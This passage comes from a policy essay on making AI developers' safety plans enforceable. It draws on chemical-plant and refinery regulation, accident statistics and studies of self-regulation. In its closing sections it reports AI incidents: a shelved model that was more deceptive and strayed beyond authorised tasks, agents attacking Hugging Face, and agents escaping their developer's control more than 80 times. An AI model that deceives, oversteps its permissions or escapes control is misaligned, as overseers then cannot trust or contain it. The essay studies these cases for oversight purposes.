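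Only a regulator's consent, or a minimum standard that the company did not write, would stop a developer from deliberately weakening its plan. Britain's offshore oil and gas rules require the regulator's consent. An operator must send a material revision of its safety case to the regulator at least three months ahead, unless the regulator allows less, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. California has no office with the staff to review AI plans in this way. It could start by requiring consent only when a developer wants to delete a threshold or a promise to halt, so that routine edits would not need approval.

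A delay can also do harm. If the laboratory had closed, the developer would have to wait until August to use a replacement test, even a better one. Officials could have the power to shorten the wait when a replacement is at least as strict. Stricter terms should take effect at once, because a company should not have to wait to respond to a new danger.

A developer could avoid all these rules by leaving the text alone and changing what it takes the text to mean. In the example, it might decide on 3 May that "outside laboratory" includes a testing company it owns. OpenAI relied on its own reading of its High cybersecurity safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of them. Anthropic's policy gives the official responsible for it the power to interpret it, but does not require the company to publish those interpretations. A clause could treat some readings as amendments:

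> If the developer relies on an interpretation of this plan to omit a safeguard that the words could reasonably require, it must publish the interpretation as an amendment. The safeguard applies until the waiting period ends.

Staff interpret a plan every day, so the clause covers only readings that remove a safeguard. Lawyers would still argue over the words "could reasonably require", and to avoid that argument a developer might add safeguards it did not need. The developer could avoid both problems by writing the sentence in its plan more clearly before training the model.

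## Whether enforceable plans reduce accidents

Inspections, penalties and rules against last-minute amendments are worthwhile only if companies do less harm when they follow their plans. There is reasonable evidence that planning laws reduce routine pollution and that inspections reduce ordinary injuries. The evidence on disasters is much weaker, largely because there are too few of them to measure an effect.

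### Accident counts at American chemical plants

Plants in the EPA's Risk Management Program must report accidents that kill or injure people or cause significant damage. The agency relied on these reports when it proposed in February 2026 to undo much of its 2024 rule. The counts below come from the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

| Plants | Accidents in 2014 | Accidents in 2023 | Change |
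|---|---|---|---|
| All registered plants | 147 | 81 | −45% |
| Refineries and chemical manufacturers | 65 | 37 | −43% |
| Plants facing the strictest duties in the 2024 rule (662 in 2023) | 50 | 35 | −30% |

The number of registered plants also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the accident rate fell slightly less than the number of accidents, by about 41%. Elsewhere in the document, the EPA gives 147 and 81 as the totals for its strictest regulatory tier alone, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

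The EPA concludes that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. But all these plants were under the EPA's programme throughout the decade, and the fall in accidents could equally reflect better equipment or the closure of old units. Enforcement is an unlikely explanation because there was so little of it. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a submission by former EPA staff, cites a government audit that counted about 35 qualified inspectors in 2020 for more than 11,000 plants. The agency aimed to inspect about 3% of plants a year. At that rate, inspecting them all would take about 33 years.

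The former staff also object that the figures cannot show the 2024 rule to be unnecessary, because its main duties do not apply until May 2027. That objection is sound, but for the same reason nobody can yet show that the rule works. The EPA was still reconsidering the rule in August 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

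Accident counts are more useful for deciding where to inspect. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years, while about 6% of all registered plants had an accident between 2014 and 2023.

### Why rare accidents hide the effect

New Jersey requires chemical plants to consider safer technology. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and it dropped a similar federal requirement partly for that reason. Three years later it decided the comparison showed little, because New Jersey's refineries and chemical plants had only zero to two reportable accidents a year.

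If a state that averages one accident a year passes a law that halves the risk, it should expect five accidents over ten years instead of ten. But a state whose law had no effect would also have five or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, and researchers usually want that probability to be below 5% before they credit the law. Explosions on the scale of Texas City are far rarer than one a year, so detecting a law's effect on them would take far longer.

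National figures include more accidents, but researchers cannot use them to compare plants under OSHA's PSM rule with similar American plants outside it, because the rule applied to covered plants nationwide from 1992.

California's 2017 refinery rule covers fewer than 20 refineries. Before the state adopted it, the research institute RAND estimated that it would cost the industry about $58 million a year. RAND also estimated that a 2015 explosion at a refinery in Torrance had cost California's drivers about $2.4 billion in higher fuel prices. On those figures, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 41 years. Accident counts could not confirm within a working lifetime that the rule had done this.

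The federal pipeline safety agency asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to regulate against such events. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), by a committee member and the staff director, summarises the resulting report, dated 2018. The committee drew on academic research and on case studies of two industries in four countries. It concluded that requiring firms to manage their own risks can help with complex hazards that differ between sites. How well this works depends on whether the regulator can audit and inspect, and whether the firms are capable of planning. The committee did not estimate how many accidents such requirements prevent, which its members thought inherently difficult to assess.

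Researchers therefore tend to study more common harms, whose rates may not rise and fall with those of the rare ones. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of ordinary injuries before the explosion, and James Baker's panel found that BP had wrongly taken this as a sign that its processes were safe.

### Studies with a comparison group

In the 1990s, 14 states passed laws requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records on just over 31,000 factories to compare those covered by these laws with those elsewhere. The covered factories cut their total toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

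The size of the benefit depends on what a plant decides to do. *The impact of pollution prevention* estimates that the average pollution prevention project cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9% to 16% in the year the plant carried it out. Switching raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had none that was detectable. A plant could therefore complete the projects in its plan and still not pollute less.

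Bennear's result is stronger evidence for requiring companies to write plans than for requiring them to follow those plans. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. The plants also report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these state programmes, warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

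A study in Pennsylvania came closer to testing whether it matters that companies keep their commitments. The state certifies workplace safety committees that meet its requirements. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at others, but that among participants, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied badly. The researchers thought that the programme probably did prevent injuries but that too few firms complied to produce an overall effect. Another possible explanation is that well-run firms both comply better and are safer for other reasons.

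California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. Because the selection was random, this is good evidence that inspections prevent ordinary injuries, but these were general safety visits, not checks on a company's own plan.

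### The argument that checkable plans improve safety

Coglianese and Crum take this view of AI, provided that someone outside the company monitors it. A company that has to study its own risks will find cheap precautions it had overlooked, and inspections keep it from abandoning them. Bennear's study supports the first claim, and the California experiment supports the second.

Evidence about pollution is hard to apply to disasters. A factory can measure its waste every year and see whether a change reduced it, but it cannot measure disaster risk as directly. The hazard analyses at Texas City missed the overfilling, so even perfect enforcement of a duty to act on their findings would not have addressed it. Enforcement would have helped more at Geismar, where Williams had identified the fix but not completed it. Coglianese and the National Academies committee on which he served also say the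 benefits depend on a capable regulator, which California lacks for AI.

### The argument that enforcement produces paperwork

The EPA now holds a version of this view. Its 2024 rule required some plants to assess whether safer technology was practicable, and in 2026 the agency called this an "overly burdensome paperwork requirement". It similarly argues that a poor outside audit could divert a plant's limited safety staff from real hazards to pointless recommendations.

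The best statistical evidence on whether enforceable plans reduce accidents comes from Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary code, which made outside certification compulsory for its members in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants with the change at other companies' plants and found no statistically significant effect of certification. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is evidence against a large one.

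The EPA's own figures weaken the paperwork argument. About two-thirds of the 2024 rule's cost, $169 million of $257 million a year, came from a duty to install at least one protective measure. The assessments that the agency calls paperwork cost $27 million. The EPA objects to the duty because it doubts that the benefits justify the cost. Accidents at the affected plants cost about $278 million a year, so the duty would have to prevent some 60% of that damage to pay for itself, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would. That is a serious objection, although the damage figure leaves out harms that the agency could not price.

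The EPA would instead order safety measures at individual plants after enforcement action, which requires inspectors. The former staff say a new inspector typically needs at least two years in the field before judging a complex process alone.

One of the agency's two proposals on audits would produce some of the missing evidence. It would require an outside audit only after a plant has two accidents in five years, provide for collecting the results, and expire after ten years. But only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023, so even ten years of audits would give a small sample.

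No study measures how much safety work enforcement displaces, but a manager expecting a visit has an incentive to first fix whatever an inspector can most easily check, which is usually the log. Whether that wastes effort depends on what the log requires. Completing a relief valve's test record honestly means testing the valve, whereas at Texas City staff could sign off a start-up step without doing it.

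### The argument for fixed requirements or licensing

Some critics of PSM want the state to set the limit itself or withhold permission to operate until the company has shown that its plant is safe. After the Chevron fire, Chemical Safety Board investigators wanted the state to require such proof from refineries. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then the Board's chairman, cited insurance figures that put losses at American refineries at about three times the European rate. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed to require licences for developers of powerful AI models.

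The former EPA staff do not ask for licensing, but they give the best practical reason for duties that apply to every plant. If officials can visit only 3% of plants a year, most companies will never receive an order written for them. They add that, in their enforcement experience, disasters usually come from known hazards that companies tolerated and rarely from unknown ones. The pollution research also somewhat supports fixed requirements, since a rule that made factories switch raw materials would have done more than one that let them choose inventory control.

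A fixed requirement can also be wrong. The EPA notes that replacing one chemical with another may bring hazards that nobody at the plant has dealt with before. At Tesoro's refinery, some of the steel damaged by hydrogen fell on the safe side of the published curve for that damage. Licensing avoids this by judging each case, but it needs more skilled officials than inspection does, and an understaffed licensing office would either delay every application or approve whatever it received. The insurance comparison is suggestive at best, because refineries differ in age, size and the price of lost production as well as in regulation.

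The claim that only such rules work is too strong, since Bennear found improvement under laws that set no limit and required no permission. The claim is harder to dismiss for disasters, which that study did not measure.

### When companies follow plans that nobody enforces

Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents before it had any outside certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Safer companies might be more likely to join, so they relied on differences in pollution-related regulatory pressure, which pushed some firms to join but should not have affected accidents directly. They estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An effect that large is somewhat suspect, because pressure over pollution may also have made plants more careful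 in general.

The same researchers used a similar method to study pollution and found that the code did not reduce it. Members' plants emitted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*). One plausible explanation is that companies keep voluntary promises mainly where breaking them would hurt the company. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

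OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits that explanation. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because, according to its safety lead Saachi Jain, it fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No known law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the framework it had designated under SB 53 contains no promise to halt development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

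The decision shows that a company can give up a planned release because of its own tests, but it is weaker evidence that voluntary plans are enough. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and state officials were already asking questions, so the company was under some legal pressure. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers would have noticed a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. They would be much less likely to notice a model that helped a stranger make a weapon. OpenAI also lost little by cancelling, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders hear mostly about the releases that companies stop, and seldom about weak test results that managers accepted.

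### Which lessons carry over to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and power. Critics of that comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about its risks. Most of these objections also apply to comparing AI with chemical plants. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide warnings, and that learning why a policy would fail in the new field is also useful.

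The speed of AI development is the largest obstacle to copying PSM. The piping fault at Geismar was in the plant for 12 years, which gave Williams and any inspector many chances to find it. PSM requires hazard analyses every five years and audits every three, which suits faults that last that long. An AI developer may replace its best model several times between audits, so its checks would have to be triggered by events such as a release or a change to a filter.

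AI developers also lack the data that engineers use to estimate rare disasters. The nuclear and aviation industries trace how small failures could combine and calculate the odds of the whole sequence, a method that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends for AI. If a gauge fails one time in ten and a separate alarm one time in 100, both fail one time in 1,000, provided the failures are independent. Often they are not. At Texas City, for example, five instruments failed on the same unit. Independence is even harder to assume for AI safeguards, because an attacker who finds a trick that fools the model can look for one that also fools the filter.

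The lessons about record-keeping also apply to AI companies. A busy employee can mark a safety finding "Complete" without checking it just as easily at an AI company as at Geismar, and comparing the record with the thing it describes would catch the error in both places. Enforcing AI safety plans also involves the same problem of auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and the same need for officials who understand what they are inspecting.

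PSM relies on published engineering codes, and this approach does not yet carry over to AI, which has few such codes. Enforcing a developer's badly chosen threshold might even do harm, by directing staff towards a test that no longer measures the danger.

Changes in safety may be easier to measure in AI than at the plants the EPA regulates, because a single AI developer can have many incidents. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. That is about as many events as the 81 reportable accidents the EPA recorded across 11,510 plants in 2023. Most of the AI incidents were probably far less serious, but there were enough of them to make a change visible. If a developer had 80 escapes one year and 40 the next, with the same number of test runs and equally good monitoring, the drop would be very unlikely to be luck.

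With a common definition of an escape and a compulsory log, officials could see within a year or two whether escapes became rarer after a developer had to follow its plan. But with every large developer under the same law, they would have trouble separating the law's effect from general improvements in technique. They would also have to assume that preventing small escapes helps to prevent large ones, and BP wrongly made the same kind of assumption about its injury rate.
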